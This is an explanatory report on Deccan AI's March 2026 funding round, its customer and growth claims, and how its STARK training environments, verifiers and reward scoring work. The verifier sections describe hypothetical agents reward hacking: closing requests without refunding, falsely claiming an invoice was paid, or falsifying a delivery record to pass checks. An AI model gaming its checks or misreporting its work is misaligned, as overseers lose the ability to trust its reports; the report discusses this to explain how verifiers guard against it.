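# Deccan AI's $25 million funding round of March 2026

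## The $25 million round and the work Deccan AI does

Deccan AI, a start-up with offices in California and India, makes training data and tests for artificial intelligence models. In March 2026 it raised $25 million in a Series A round, typically the first in which professional funds buy a sizeable stake in a young company. The Indian investment firm A91 Partners led the round, joined by Susquehanna International Group and Prosus Ventures.

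News of the deal came out over three days. *Deccan AI*, an entry in Briter's database of start-up funding, is dated 25 March. Entrepreneur India's *Deccan AI Bags USD 25 Mn in Series A Round* (2026) appeared on 26 March, and Deccan AI (2026) issued a press release on 27 March. JSA (2026), the law firm that advised A91, confirmed the outline of the deal on 10 April. Deccan AI's *$25M in Series A* (2026) gave a longer account of the company's plans on 14 April.

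None of them disclosed a valuation or how much each investor paid. The $25 million would have bought a quarter of the company if it was worth $100 million after the deal, or a tenth if it was worth $250 million. According to JSA, several earlier backers held SAFEs, contracts under which an investor pays now and receives shares at a later funding round. This complicated the deal because the lawyers had to fit these holders into the ownership table alongside the new funds.

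Accounts of how Deccan AI will use the money emphasize different things. The company's release listed its work for AI laboratories first, promising to invest in "the most pressing problems in the foundation model space", followed by data for enterprises and robotics. Entrepreneur India and JSA both said the money would go to products for large companies, including software for evaluating and monitoring AI systems. The April post covers both, with plans for new kinds of simulated training tasks, data for robots and wider distribution of the enterprise software. Deccan AI did not publish how it would divide the money among these uses. Entrepreneur India reported that the company had started out serving AI laboratories and had since shifted towards businesses, but the stated uses of the money don't show how far.

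### The investors and their reasons

Four former partners of the venture capital firm Peak XV founded A91 in 2018 to back growing Indian businesses, according to Pathak's *A91 Partners closes $665 Mn Fund III*. It has invested in insurance, cosmetics and home appliances. Its third fund planned to invest $10 million to $50 million in each of 15 companies, according to *A91 Fund III (IFC-50726)* (2025), Early Warning System's summary of a disclosure by the World Bank's private-sector arm. A $25 million round fits that range, but this was A91's first investment in an AI start-up, according to Venture Intelligence's *Data curating firm Deccan AI raises $25-M from A91 Partners, Susquehanna, Prosus*, which summarises an Economic Times report. A91's decision to lead the round is therefore better evidence that it judged the business promising than that specialists endorsed the technology.

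Susquehanna's *What We Do* describes trading as the firm's core business and lists growth equity and Asian venture capital among its other activities. Prosus Ventures is the venture team of Prosus, a technology group with e-commerce businesses in Latin America, Europe and India. According to Prosus' *Investing to change the world*, the team committed more than $400 million in its 2025 financial year, including $88 million to AI. It looks for young AI companies that could change how online shops work, including their customer support. Prosus Ventures had already invested in Deccan AI, so it probably knew the company better than a new investor would, but it also had an earlier stake to protect.

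Kaushik Anand, a partner at A91, said the firm invested because evaluation and monitoring will be essential for companies moving from experiments with AI to real use. Rukesh Reddy, Deccan AI's founder, argued that it is much easier to make an AI system work in a demonstration than to make it handle business decisions with serious consequences. He said the money would help close that gap.

In the release, Deccan AI also said that it had grown tenfold in the previous year, without saying what it had measured, and that it worked with a majority of the "Magnificent 7", the big American technology companies that include Microsoft and Nvidia. It said its network had more than one million contributors, the freelancers who write, check and grade its data. Entrepreneur India reported that the company had around ten customers and named Google DeepMind and Snowflake as reported clients.

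### From raw text to a working agent

Deccan AI sells to large companies and to frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models. The large companies buy software for running and monitoring AI in their own operations. The labs buy material for post-training, which teaches a language model to follow instructions and complete tasks after it has learned from bulk text. Suppliers across the trade sell much the same goods. In a profile of the rival firm Mercor, Contrary Research lists human feedback, worked examples, evaluations, grading criteria and simulated workplaces, all of which Deccan AI also supplies in some form.

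An online shop might want an agent, a language model that can operate software as well as write, to handle refund requests. A customer writes that the headphones they bought 40 days ago for $240 have stopped working. The shop accepts returns of any item within 30 days and faulty items within 90, and a manager must approve refunds above $200. A competent employee would look up the order, confirm the date and price, find the rule for faulty goods, ask the manager, refund the original card once the manager agrees, and write to the customer. An agent would wrongly refuse the refund if it applied only the 30-day rule, or issue it without permission if it missed the approval rule.

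The model behind the agent begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. By the end it can write a fluent apology, but it has never used the shop's order system. Given the customer's complaint, it may add a second complaint in the same tone, because on many web pages one complaint follows another. The text used at this stage comes mostly from people who wrote it for other purposes, and experts write none of it to order.

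Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate worked examples of good answers or actions, is the first stage that uses human work made to order. An experienced support worker handles the headphone case while a program records every step: the searches and their results, the request to the manager, the refund, and the final message. This full record is called a trajectory, or a golden trajectory if experts have checked that it is correct. As in pre-training, the model learns by prediction. At each point in the record it predicts what the worker did next, and training adjusts its internal numbers to make the worker's actual choice more probable. After training on enough trajectories that cover enough kinds of refund, the model tends to look up the order before it promises anything. For robots, the demonstrations are physical tasks, which Deccan AI plans to record both from the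 viewpoint of the person doing them and from outside, with labels that mark where an attempt failed.

Deccan AI argues in its April post that expert-written examples show what good work looks like but not how to recover in the middle of a long task. A good worker seldom makes the mistakes of a half-trained model, so few of the examples an agent imitates cover what to do after, for instance, entering a wrong order number and pulling up another customer's purchase. The company calls this a limit of what supervised training can teach. That is probably too strong, since an expert can also start from a mistake and record the repair. But there are so many possible mistakes that paying experts to demonstrate a repair for each would get expensive.

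### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on scores instead of worked examples. The model attempts a task, a person or program scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from human judgments of which answers are better. Suppose the shop has to tell the customer that the refund will take ten days. The model writes two versions of the message and an expert picks one. From thousands of such choices, a second model, the reward model, learns to score any message, usually giving the higher score to the one people would prefer. In the standard formula, if messages A and B score *a* and *b*, the chance that an expert prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. The language model then trains against the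 reward model's scores, so people don't have to read every attempt.

Here the expert makes a comparison, which takes far less time than a demonstration. Comparisons work well for judging tone and clarity. They work less well for judging whether the shop has issued the refund, because the expert may see only the message, such as "Your money is on its way", and none of the shop's records.

The agent attempts the refund, and is scored on it, in an RL environment. This is a simulated workplace, here a copy of the shop's order system filled with invented customers, where the agent can issue wrong refunds without costing anyone money. Deeptune, a start-up whose $43 million round Fortune (2026) reported on 19 March, calls its environments "training gyms" and builds them around the daily work of accountants, customer support staff and others. Deccan AI sells its versions under the name STARK. The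 copy must match the real system in details such as the exact form in which each tool accepts commands, who has permission to do what, and how often a program may call the system. If the copy leaves out the manager's approval step, for example, the agent will learn to issue refunds without approval.

A verifier, a program that checks whether the agent completed a step or a task correctly, does the scoring. For the headphones, it might check that the system holds exactly one refund of $240 to the original card, that the manager's approval was recorded before the refund, and that no other customer's order has changed. Engineers can write the code, but someone who knows the work has to say what counts as correct. That person also supplies the case, which consists of the customer's message, the system's starting data, and a rule that a careless reader would miss.

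The model might now try the case eight times and pass three times. Training makes the choices in those three attempts more likely and the choices in the other five less likely, then moves on to the next case. The pass rate is the share of attempts that succeed, here three in eight. In methods that compare attempts with one another, a case is useful only if its pass rate is above zero and below one. If all eight attempts fail, none scores higher than the others, and the model learns nothing from them.

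This explains why Deccan AI describes SFT as the step that makes reinforcement learning viable. The company also claims that the quality of the fine-tuned model determines the most that reinforcement learning can achieve. The argument about pass rates doesn't establish this stronger claim, because a model that succeeds only once in a hundred tries can still learn from its successes and might improve a great deal with practice.

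A verifier that checks only whether the customer's request shows as closed can give full marks to an agent that closes requests without refunding anyone. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task the score was meant to measure. Deccan AI says that its verifiers check every action in a sequence. That would prevent some of these shortcuts, but it could also fail an agent that reached the right result by a sensible route the verifier's author hadn't thought of. Someone has to decide which steps are required, such as the manager's approval, and which are only habit, such as searching by order number when the customer's email address would do.

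Code can't grade the message to the customer well, so an expert writes a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to grade an answer. A rubric for this message might give two points for the correct amount and one for a realistic date, and subtract two for any promise that the shop doesn't make. The scores can be used in reinforcement learning just as a verifier's can, but they are more subjective, since two graders may disagree about what date is realistic.

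### Testing the agent

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model or agent does well and badly. It can use the same environment, verifiers and rubrics as training, with the learning switched off. The shop might test the agent on 50 refund cases it never met in training and find that it passes 41, or 82%. The nine failures are often more useful than the pass rate. If six come from skipping the manager's approval, whoever trains the model knows what sort of trajectory or practice case to buy next. It therefore makes sense to sell evaluations and training data together, and a company that sells both has a commercial interest in what its tests find.

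High scores are hard to reach on long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will finish the six-step headphone refund without error about 89% of the time, and a twenty-step task about 67% of the time. Deccan AI centers its marketing on the word "superaccuracy", which means staying accurate through every step of a task.

An agent still needs testing after it starts work. The shop may cut the period for faulty goods to 60 days, or the lab that makes the underlying model may release a version that behaves a little differently, and an agent that passed in March can start failing in May. Anand was referring to this need when he explained A91's investment. Deccan AI's product for it is Helix, which scores an agent's live work against expert rubrics. Another product, EnterpriseOS, runs agents for back-office tasks. According to Venture Intelligence,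 the company is aiming these products mainly at Fortune 500 firms and hopes to reach them through their global capability centres (GCCs), the offices, often in India, where multinationals run their own back-office or technical work.

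## What company statements and corporate records establish

### The tenfold growth claim

When it announced the round, Deccan AI said that it "grew by 10x last year". This may well refer to annual revenue, but it could also refer to contracts signed, tasks delivered, or the latest month's sales compared with the same month a year earlier. These measures can give very different growth figures.

Suppose a firm bills its customers $100,000 in every month of one year, then grows by the same percentage each month of the next until it bills $1 million in December. Its monthly billings have grown tenfold since the previous December, but its annual sales have grown only 4.3 times, from $1.2 million to about $5.2 million. Someone who heard "10x" and multiplied the first year's sales by ten would expect $12 million, more than double the true amount. The monthly comparison honestly describes the business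 as it is now, but the reader needs to know which comparison the firm is making.

The starting figure matters just as much. A firm that grows from $500,000 to $5 million in sales might get most of the increase from a single contract with a large AI laboratory. Growing from $5 million to $50 million takes ten times as much new business and would be much stronger evidence that the firm can deliver at scale. It is also unclear whether "last year" in the release of 27 March 2026 meant the calendar year 2025 or the Indian financial year that was about to end.

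The company published one figure near both the start and the end of this period, the size of its freelancer network. In May 2025 Deccan AI reported over 500,000 people, and in March 2026 more than a million. The network roughly doubled in those ten months, so it probably isn't what grew tenfold.

### A revenue figure for the Indian company

One possible starting figure comes from *Deccan AI*, a profile in the start-up database of the Indian business publisher Inc42. It gives revenue of at least ₹4.7 crore (₹47 million) for the financial year 2025, which ran from April 2024 to March 2025. *IITian's US-based startup Deccan AI raises ₹235 cr in maiden funding* (Mishra, 2026) equated the $25 million round with ₹235 crore, a rate of ₹94 to the dollar. At that rate, ₹47 million is $500,000, and ten times as much is $5 million. At ₹85 to the dollar, which is closer to the rate during that financial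 year, the figures are about $553,000 and $5.5 million.

Inc42's profile is titled Deccan AI Automation Private Limited, which is only the Indian company in the group. That company existed for less than half of the financial year, so it would be a mistake to conclude that Deccan AI's revenue grew from $0.5 million to $5 million.

The American company is Deccan.ai, Inc., a Delaware corporation. Deccan AI's *Updated Terms of Service* (2026) list the Indian company among its "affiliates and subsidiaries". Deccan AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026) forms part of the contracts between Deccan.ai, Inc. and its customers, and the *Data Processing Agreement* (2025) names Deccan.ai, Inc. as the provider of the services.

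A laboratory's fees would therefore normally go to the American company, which probably pays the Indian company for work done in India. If a laboratory paid $1 million and the American company passed on $400,000 of it, the Indian company would report revenue of $400,000 while the group earned $1 million. The Indian company's revenue would then mostly reflect what the group spends in India. Adding the two companies' revenues would count the $400,000 twice. None of the legal documents gives the terms of such payments, so the group's sales can't be worked out from the ₹4.7 crore.

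The ₹4.7 crore also covers less than a full year. *DECCAN AI AUTOMATION PRIVATE LIMITED* (2026), a copy of the company's entry in the Indian registry, lists the date of incorporation as 21 October 2024, which left 162 days in the financial year, or 44% of a full year. If the company earned money at a constant rate, ₹4.7 crore in 162 days is equivalent to ₹10.6 crore in a year, or about $1.1 million. Multiplying that by ten gives about $11 million instead of $5 million.

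The business seems to be older than the Indian company. Preqin, a database of private investments, dates the founding to 2023. Deccan AI's cookie policy, which has an effective date of 11 April 2024, describes a working platform under an earlier brand name, Soul AI. That date isn't fully reliable, because the policy also names the Indian company, which didn't exist until late October 2024. Someone must have edited the policy without changing the date. Any revenue from before the Indian company existed would be missing from its figure.

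The source of the ₹4.7 crore figure is also unclear. The copy of the registry entry, last updated on 20 February 2026, gives no date for the company's latest accounts. Inc42 says its database combines public records, company filings, its own research and outside datasets, but doesn't specify which produced the revenue figure. The figure may well be accurate, but it covers one company over five months, so it can't serve as the starting point for the tenfold claim.

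### Who owns the Indian company, and how many people work there

The Indian company began with paid-up capital of ₹10,000, or about $106. According to Inc42, its only shareholders on the day it was incorporated were Venkat Reddy, whose stake rounds to 100%, and Rukesh Reddy, the founder quoted in the March release. So the American company didn't own the Indian one at that point. It may have bought the shares since, and the phrase "affiliates and subsidiaries" would fit either arrangement.

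If the American company controls the Indian one, the group can report both as a single business, leaving out payments between them, and an investor who buys shares in the American company gets an interest in both. Otherwise, the investor would need separate contracts to get a claim on the Indian company's earnings. JSA, A91's law firm, said it had advised on the group's "cross-border structure", which suggests its lawyers dealt with the question of control. The firm didn't describe the structure or name the company that issued the new shares.

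Estimates of the number of employees vary widely. Inc42 lists 534, while Bitscale, a directory of companies for sales teams, listed 118 on 18 February 2026, including 39 in engineering and two in marketing. Neither explains how it counted. One might include long-term contractors or cover a different part of the group. Both figures are much smaller than the freelancer network, whose members aren't employees.

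Inc42's headcount figure is probably much more recent than its revenue figure. If both described the same period, revenue of ₹4.7 crore divided among 534 employees would be about ₹88,000 ($940) each for more than five months, which would hardly cover engineers' salaries even in Hyderabad. A later headcount would fit a business that has grown quickly since March 2025, but it only weakly supports the tenfold claim, because a start-up can also hire hundreds of people with its investors' money.

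Bitscale also lists annual revenue of $25 million, but it gives no source, and directories of this kind often fill in revenue with estimates. Bitscale dated its entry five weeks before news of the round, so the match with the $25 million investment is probably a coincidence. If the figure is right, and if annual revenue was what grew tenfold, Deccan AI's revenue the year before would have been $2.5 million, which is compatible with an Indian company taking in $500,000 over part of a year.

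Deccan AI's two funding releases, its legal documents and the Indian registry entry don't give the group's revenue, its profit or the share of its income that comes from its largest customers. An investor would want to know the customer share almost as much as the revenue, because if a single laboratory accounted for 40% of sales and then moved its work elsewhere, sales could fall steeply the year after growing tenfold.

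### Customers

The "Magnificent 7" are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. A majority of them is at least four, but Deccan AI named none in the March release. In May 2025, however, it had said that it supported the "frontier model work" of companies such as Snowflake and Google, which Alphabet owns.

Abrar (2025) repeated both names that September in the Business Standard article *Prosus scales up India AI play amid global headwinds*. The article also gives the company's figure of 500,000 freelancers, which suggests that the details came from the release and not from Google. Entrepreneur India later reported that Google DeepMind was a client. Although none of these accounts quotes anyone at Google confirming the relationship, Google is probably a customer, because a young supplier that depends on the big laboratories would take a serious risk by naming one falsely.

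Even counting Google, at least three of the seven remain unnamed. Suppliers to AI laboratories often have to keep their work confidential, so the missing names aren't a sign that the claim is false, but they do make it impossible to check. It is also unclear how much "working with" a company involves. Deccan AI could count Microsoft as a customer whether one team there ordered a small, month-long trial or bought training data every week for a year.

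Snowflake, which sells cloud software for storing and analysing data, isn't one of the seven, but the evidence for it is better. In the May 2025 release, its principal software engineer Rajhans Samdani said that evaluating powerful AI systems requires high-quality data and that Deccan AI had provided "exactly that". Samdani was talking about agents and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Samdani added that Deccan AI had adapted quickly as Snowflake improved how it ran its benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing systems.

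A named employee has confirmed that Snowflake used Deccan AI for validation and testing. The statement appeared in the supplier's own press release, and suppliers choose satisfied customers for these, but it is much firmer evidence than a reference to an unnamed majority of seven companies. Samdani described only data for testing systems, whereas the release's phrase "frontier model work" suggests help with building the models themselves. The release leaves out how much Snowflake bought and whether it ordered again.

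Entrepreneur India reports that Deccan AI has around ten customers. If, as claimed, at least four of them are among the world's largest technology companies, those companies make up about 40% of the customer list and could easily provide most of the revenue. That would be impressive for such a young supplier, but it would also leave Deccan AI dependent on a few buyers with strong bargaining power.

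### Investments before the 2026 round

Prosus Ventures invested in Deccan AI in May 2025, so Mishra was wrong to call the March 2026 round the company's "maiden funding". Deccan AI's release at the time of the Prosus investment quoted Apoorve Goyal, a managing director at Prosus, on the deal. Abrar described the deal as the first of three investments in AI start-ups that Prosus had made in India within four months. JSA mentioned "multiple existing SAFE investors", so others had also invested before 2026, unless Prosus held several of the SAFEs through different funds, which would be unusual.

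The company didn't disclose how much Prosus invested in 2025. The other two start-ups on Abrar's list raised $4.2 million and $2.5 million, each with the venture firm Accel investing alongside Prosus. This suggests that Prosus' first investment in Deccan AI was also in the low millions, but two companies are too few to confirm it.

Inc42 lists total funding of $25 million or more and counts a single funding event, probably because it had no amount to record for 2025. The true total may therefore be higher. Some of the $25 million may also not be new, because companies sometimes include money from earlier SAFEs in a round's announced size when those SAFEs convert into shares. Neither Deccan AI nor JSA said whether that happened here.

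Preqin's profile of Deccan AI lists an investment of undisclosed size by Prosus Ventures in May 2026, two months after the $25 million round. This is almost certainly the 2025 investment with the wrong year. The same profile dates the company's most recent deal to 28 May 2025, and the purposes it gives for the 2026 money (product development, a larger team and growth in the market) are those that Deccan AI listed in May 2025. The profile is careless elsewhere too, naming Rukesh Reddy as the founder and then stating a paragraph later that nobody has named the founder.

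### How a SAFE turns into shares

SAFE stands for "simple agreement for future equity". A start-up that is a few months old is hard to value, and a SAFE lets the start-up and its investors put off agreeing on a share price until the company sells shares at a fixed price, usually in its Series A.

Early investors take more risk and want a better price in return, so many SAFEs have a valuation cap, the highest company valuation at which the money can convert into shares. In a common version, the post-money SAFE, dividing the amount paid by the cap gives the investor's share of the company just before the new investors come in. JSA didn't disclose the terms of Deccan AI's SAFEs, so the example below is hypothetical.

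An early backer invests $1 million with a cap of $10 million and gets 10% of the company. A later backer invests $2 million with a cap of $40 million and gets 5%. The founders keep the other 85%. New investors then agree to invest $25 million for a quarter of the company, which values it at $100 million after the deal. If the founders hold 8.5 million shares, the result is as follows.

| Holder | Amount paid | Shares | Price per share | Stake before new money | Stake after |
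|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | – | 8,500,000 | – | 85% | 63.75% |
| First SAFE | $1 million | 1,000,000 | $1.00 | 10% | 7.5% |
| Second SAFE | $2 million | 500,000 | $4.00 | 5% | 3.75% |
| New investors | $25 million | 3,333,333 | $7.50 | 0% | 25% |

The first backer's $1 million is now worth $7.5 million. Without a cap, it would have converted at the same price as the new money and bought only about 1% of the company. The SAFE holders' shares come out of the founders' stake, which is 63.75% after the round instead of 75%. A real deal would usually also set aside shares for employees, which would reduce the founders' stake further.

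The new investors get a full quarter of the company only if the share price calculation includes the SAFEs. The company is worth $75 million before the deal, and dividing that by all 10 million shares, including those from the SAFEs, gives a price of $7.50. Dividing by only the founders' 8.5 million shares would give a price of $8.82, and $25 million would then buy only about 22% of the company. This mistake is easier to make when there are several SAFEs on different terms.

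SAFEs also make it harder for outsiders to judge how fast a company has grown. A cap is a negotiated limit, not a valuation of the whole business. If Prosus used a SAFE in 2025, which no one has confirmed, there would be no earlier share price to compare with the 2026 price. Prosus invested again in the March round, so it would then also own shares bought at two different prices.

### Since the round

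Deccan AI updated its terms of service and data addendum on 18 May 2026, after the April post about its plans. The addendum promises customers a current list of the outside firms that handle their personal data. The published version left those firms' locations blank and included an instruction that the list "should be completed before publication". The mistake is small, but lawyers for the large companies Deccan AI hopes to win as customers would notice it before signing.

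On 10 July, Prosus' *Telangana and Andhra Pradesh to play a critical role* (2026) listed Purva Bhandari, "Co-founder, Deccan AI", among the speakers at a discussion in Hyderabad about the use of AI in the two Indian states. Both of the company's funding releases had named only Rukesh Reddy as its founder. Prosus' account covers farming, health care and manufacturing, but not Deccan AI's sales or customers.

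## How the products work, according to Deccan AI's own documents

Deccan AI has published much more about its products than about its sales. The most detailed documents cover STARK (Simulated environments, Trajectories, and Agentic RL Kit), the company's line of RL environments. AI labs can train models in STARK, and large companies can use it to test agents before giving them access to live systems.

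### How Deccan AI builds an environment

Each environment begins with a simulated server, a working copy of a business application such as the project-tracking program Jira. According to Deccan AI's *Introducing STARK RL Environments* (2026), the copy follows the same rules as the original and keeps irreversible actions irreversible. This realism matters because Microsoft researchers found in *Echoverse* (2026) that training in shallow simulated worlds was worse than no training.

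In the basic version, the agent sends commands directly to the server. Deccan AI also offers environments where the agent works through a web browser, a desktop screen or a coding workspace. It described these as plans in April 2026 and listed them as part of the product by 25 May. Its dataset catalogue now lists browser tasks in five imitation web products, including Xalendly, Xubspot and Xira, whose names suggest Calendly, HubSpot and Jira.

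Someone who does the job then writes the task. For example, a heavy user of Jira writes Jira tasks from daily experience. The data in the system imitates a real company's transactions, with the identifying details removed. Deccan AI argues that tasks written by a language model share the model's blind spots, so an agent trained on them learns to satisfy a judge with the same blind spots.

It is hard, however, to have experts write tasks in large numbers. According to Zhang (2026), in *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a review of the field, hand-written collections usually hold a few dozen to a few hundred tasks. That is enough to test a model but far too few to train one. Many researchers therefore generate tasks with programs and discard the bad ones. One system Zhang describes keeps a task only if a strong model solves it at least once in 16 tries, which removes about half of the tasks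 that passed earlier checks. Deccan AI can draw on a very large network of freelancers, but its STARK documents don't give the number of tasks in an environment.

An expert then carries out the task to produce the golden trajectory. Deccan AI says on its product page, *Train and evaluate your agents in enterprise-grade RL environments*, that people and automated checks review every trajectory and that customers can replay them. Replaying one is also a good way to test the verifiers, because if the expert's solution doesn't get full marks, the verifier is probably wrong.

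Before each attempt, STARK restores the server's database to a saved copy, byte for byte. Otherwise, if an agent paid an invoice in one attempt, the invoice would already be paid at the start of the next, and an agent might get full marks for doing nothing. Deccan AI tests its environments for such unwanted changes, known as state drift. It also tests how they behave under heavy use and whether they are deterministic, meaning that the same actions from the same starting point always have the same result.

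Other suppliers build environments the same way. Scale AI, a rival, describes tasks that start from a known state, servers that reset between runs, complete records of the agent's actions, and expert-designed verifiers that check for real changes in the system. Any advantage STARK has must come from the quality of its copies, tasks and checks.

### A complete task

Deccan AI mentions a task in which an agent must confirm that a purchase order is approved and the goods have arrived before it tries to pay an invoice. The company gives no further details, so the version below is invented but follows its description of how STARK works.

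A colleague in a wholesaler's accounts department writes to the agent: "Kestrel Packaging is chasing us for the March boxes. Please pay them if everything is in order." The company's policy allows payment only if the order has approval and all the goods on the invoice have arrived. The database contains these records:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Order 412, March | 500 boxes at $4 each, approved |
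| Deliveries for order 412 | 300 boxes on 10 March, 200 boxes on 17 March |
| Invoice 7731 | $2,000 for order 412, unpaid |
| Order 430, April | 500 boxes at $4 each, approved, nothing delivered |
| Invoice 7713 | $2,000 for order 430, unpaid |

The agent has six tools. It can search invoices, open an order, list deliveries, correct a delivery record, pay an invoice and reply to the colleague. If it tries to approve an order, the server rejects the request.

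The expert searches for Kestrel's unpaid invoices, finds two for the same amount, and opens both orders to see which is for March. The expert then lists the deliveries for order 412, confirms that they total 500, pays invoice 7731 and tells the colleague. In the correct end state, the database holds one new payment of $2,000 against invoice 7731, and the other invoice, the orders and the delivery records are unchanged.

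STARK runs five verifiers on every task. Their names are a little confusing, because the "end-state verifier" checks what the agent told the user, while the "SQL verifier" (SQL is the standard language for querying databases) checks what happened in the database.

| Verifier | What it would check here |
|---|---|
| Trace | The agent opened order 412 and listed its deliveries before paying |
| SQL | There is one new payment of $2,000 against invoice 7731; any other change costs marks |
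| End-state | The reply gives the right invoice and amount, with no internal database codes |
| Golden trajectory | The agent's steps compare well with the expert's |
| Golden response | The reply agrees with the expert's reply |

The trace and golden trajectory verifiers check individual steps, and the others check the finished task. Deccan AI doesn't explain how the first two differ. Perhaps the trace verifier checks for required steps and the golden trajectory verifier for unnecessary ones.

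The company says it weights the five scores so that completing the task counts for more than describing it well, but it doesn't publish the weights. Suppose the SQL verifier is worth 60 points, the trace verifier 20, the end-state verifier 10, and the other two 5 each. An agent that falsely says it has paid could get 15 points for a well-written reply. An agent that pays the right invoice without checking the deliveries gets 75, even though it was just lucky that the boxes had arrived.

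A third agent sees the delivery of 300 boxes but overlooks the second delivery, changes the record of the first to 500 and pays. Without a penalty for side effects, it would score 95 despite having falsified a record, so the penalty has to be large.

The lucky agent's score of 75 is in tension with Deccan AI's statement that the wrong sequence of commands is a failure even if the result looks correct. A simple weighted sum wouldn't guarantee that such an agent fails. One solution is to give no credit unless the essential checks pass. *Agentic Environments*, a product page from the rival company Turing, describes this kind of reward as the default. It also describes an all-or-nothing score and a score equal to the share of checks passed.

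Deccan AI wrongly calls its SQL verifier "unique among enterprise gyms". *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, by Malay, Nayak and colleagues, also uses SQL verifiers to score agents on 1,150 tasks in areas such as email, human resources and customer service. Zhang describes comparing databases as the main method for checking agents that use business tools. Deccan AI's separate penalty for side effects may be more distinctive, but a verifier that compares the whole database with the correct end state would also catch the falsified delivery.

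Suppliers and researchers disagree about whether to check the path. Malay and colleagues judge only the final state, and Turing says its verifiers accept several valid solutions. In the invoice task, checking only the final state would pass the agent that ignored the deliveries. But a strict comparison with the expert's path would penalise an agent that found the March order through the delivery list.

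### How scores become a training signal

Deccan AI supplies the environment and the scores, and STARK connects to standard software that the customer can use for training. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt gets an advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores vary). Training favours the choices in attempts with a positive advantage over those in attempts with a negative one, and a larger advantage has a stronger effect.

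Suppose an attempt at the invoice task scores 1 if it passes every check and 0 otherwise, and that two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure has (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Other results give different values:

| Successes in 8 attempts | Mean score | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
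|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, there is no training signal, although the lab still pays for the computing. If seven succeed, the one failure gets a large negative advantage. This is why server reliability under heavy use matters. If the agent does everything right in all eight attempts but the server times out during one, training will push hard against the correct choices in that attempt.

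A lab can estimate in advance how often a task will be useful. If the model passes a task 1% of the time, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts will contain both a success and a failure. That share rises to about 90% at a pass rate of 25% and about 99% at 50%, then falls to 15% once the model passes 98% of the time.

So a task's difficulty has to suit the model that will train on it. Zhang explains that the signal is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the pass rate, so it is strongest when the model succeeds half the time. Zhang recommends keeping tasks within a middle range and measuring them again as the model improves, since a task that was ideal one month may be too easy the next.

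Deccan AI advertises STARK tasks as "built to expose where [models] break". That is useful in a test, but a task the model always fails is worthless for training with pass-or-fail scores. The company doesn't explain in its STARK documents how it matches tasks to a customer's model.

Small changes in wording can make a task much easier or harder. Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026) describes a set of calendar tasks built by Turing. Agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the instructions gave each calendar's exact identifier, but only about 40% when the instructions described the calendars in ordinary language. Similarly, if the colleague in the invoice task asked for "invoice 7731" instead of "the March boxes", the agent would no longer have to work out which of the two invoices to pay.

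Partial credit can also make a very hard task useful. If all eight attempts fail but three check the deliveries, those three can score higher than the rest, and training will encourage checking. But the agent may learn to collect the easy points and never finish the job.

Deccan AI cites WebArena to show that agents need this kind of practice. On that test, agents based on GPT-4 completed 10.63% of web tasks, while people completed 78%. Those agents are several generations old. In July, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its own version of EnterpriseOps-Gym, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 51%. That leaves plenty of room for training, but a supplier that based the difficulty of its tasks on GPT-4's failures would produce many that today's models always pass.

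### The ceiling on fine-tuning

In its April post, Deccan AI argues that adding expert examples helps only up to a point. Beyond that, the model has to learn from outcomes, because its own actions keep changing the situation during a long task.

There is good reason to expect this, because fine-tuning trains the model to agree with the expert at each step, whether or not the invoice gets paid. A model might match the expert on 19 of 20 steps and pay the wrong supplier on the last. RL scores the result, so it penalises that whole attempt. It can also reward a solution that is better than the expert's, which imitation cannot do.

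Fine-tuning determines how much of the practice in RL is useful at the start, which is more accurate than the company's claim that the fine-tuned model sets a ceiling on RL. If fine-tuning raises the pass rate on a task from 1% to 25%, the share of useful groups rises from 8% to 90%. RL can then take the results far beyond the starting point. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a software agent went from 11% to 20% with fine-tuning and then to 39% with RL.

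Zhang sees an even narrower role for fine-tuning. The lab should stop once the model can use its tools in the right format and pass some of the tasks. Too much imitation can make the model less likely to try new things, which RL depends on. For a company that sells both examples and environments, this advice would mean selling fewer examples to some customers.

Deccan AI's robotics data weakens its other claim, that examples can't teach a model to recover from mistakes. Its catalogue includes FailRec, which produces robot failures and recoveries in a simulator. A program checks the recoveries to the end of the task, and they serve as examples for a robot to imitate. *FailSafe* (2025), an academic project, similarly generates failures and workable recovery actions, and uses them to train a model that helps robots recover. A simulator can produce such recoveries far more cheaply than paid experts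 could.

The rest of the robotics line consists mainly of recordings of people at work. Deccan AI says it has collected more than 20,000 hours of first-person video and other sensor data in homes, factories and warehouses. It also offers whole-body recordings from motion-capture suits and video labeled with the position of each hand joint. The first-person footage also includes examples of recovery, in which people fumble and correct themselves.

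### The arithmetic of superaccuracy

"Superaccuracy" is easier to reach when an agent repairs some of its own errors. Suppose an agent gets each step of a 20-step task right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. If it never repairs an error, it will complete 0.99^20 of its tasks correctly, or about 82%. If it catches and repairs half of its errors, the error rate falls to 0.5% per step and it will complete 0.995^20 correctly, or about 90%. A department that handles 1,000 invoices would then have about 95 mishandled invoices instead of 182.

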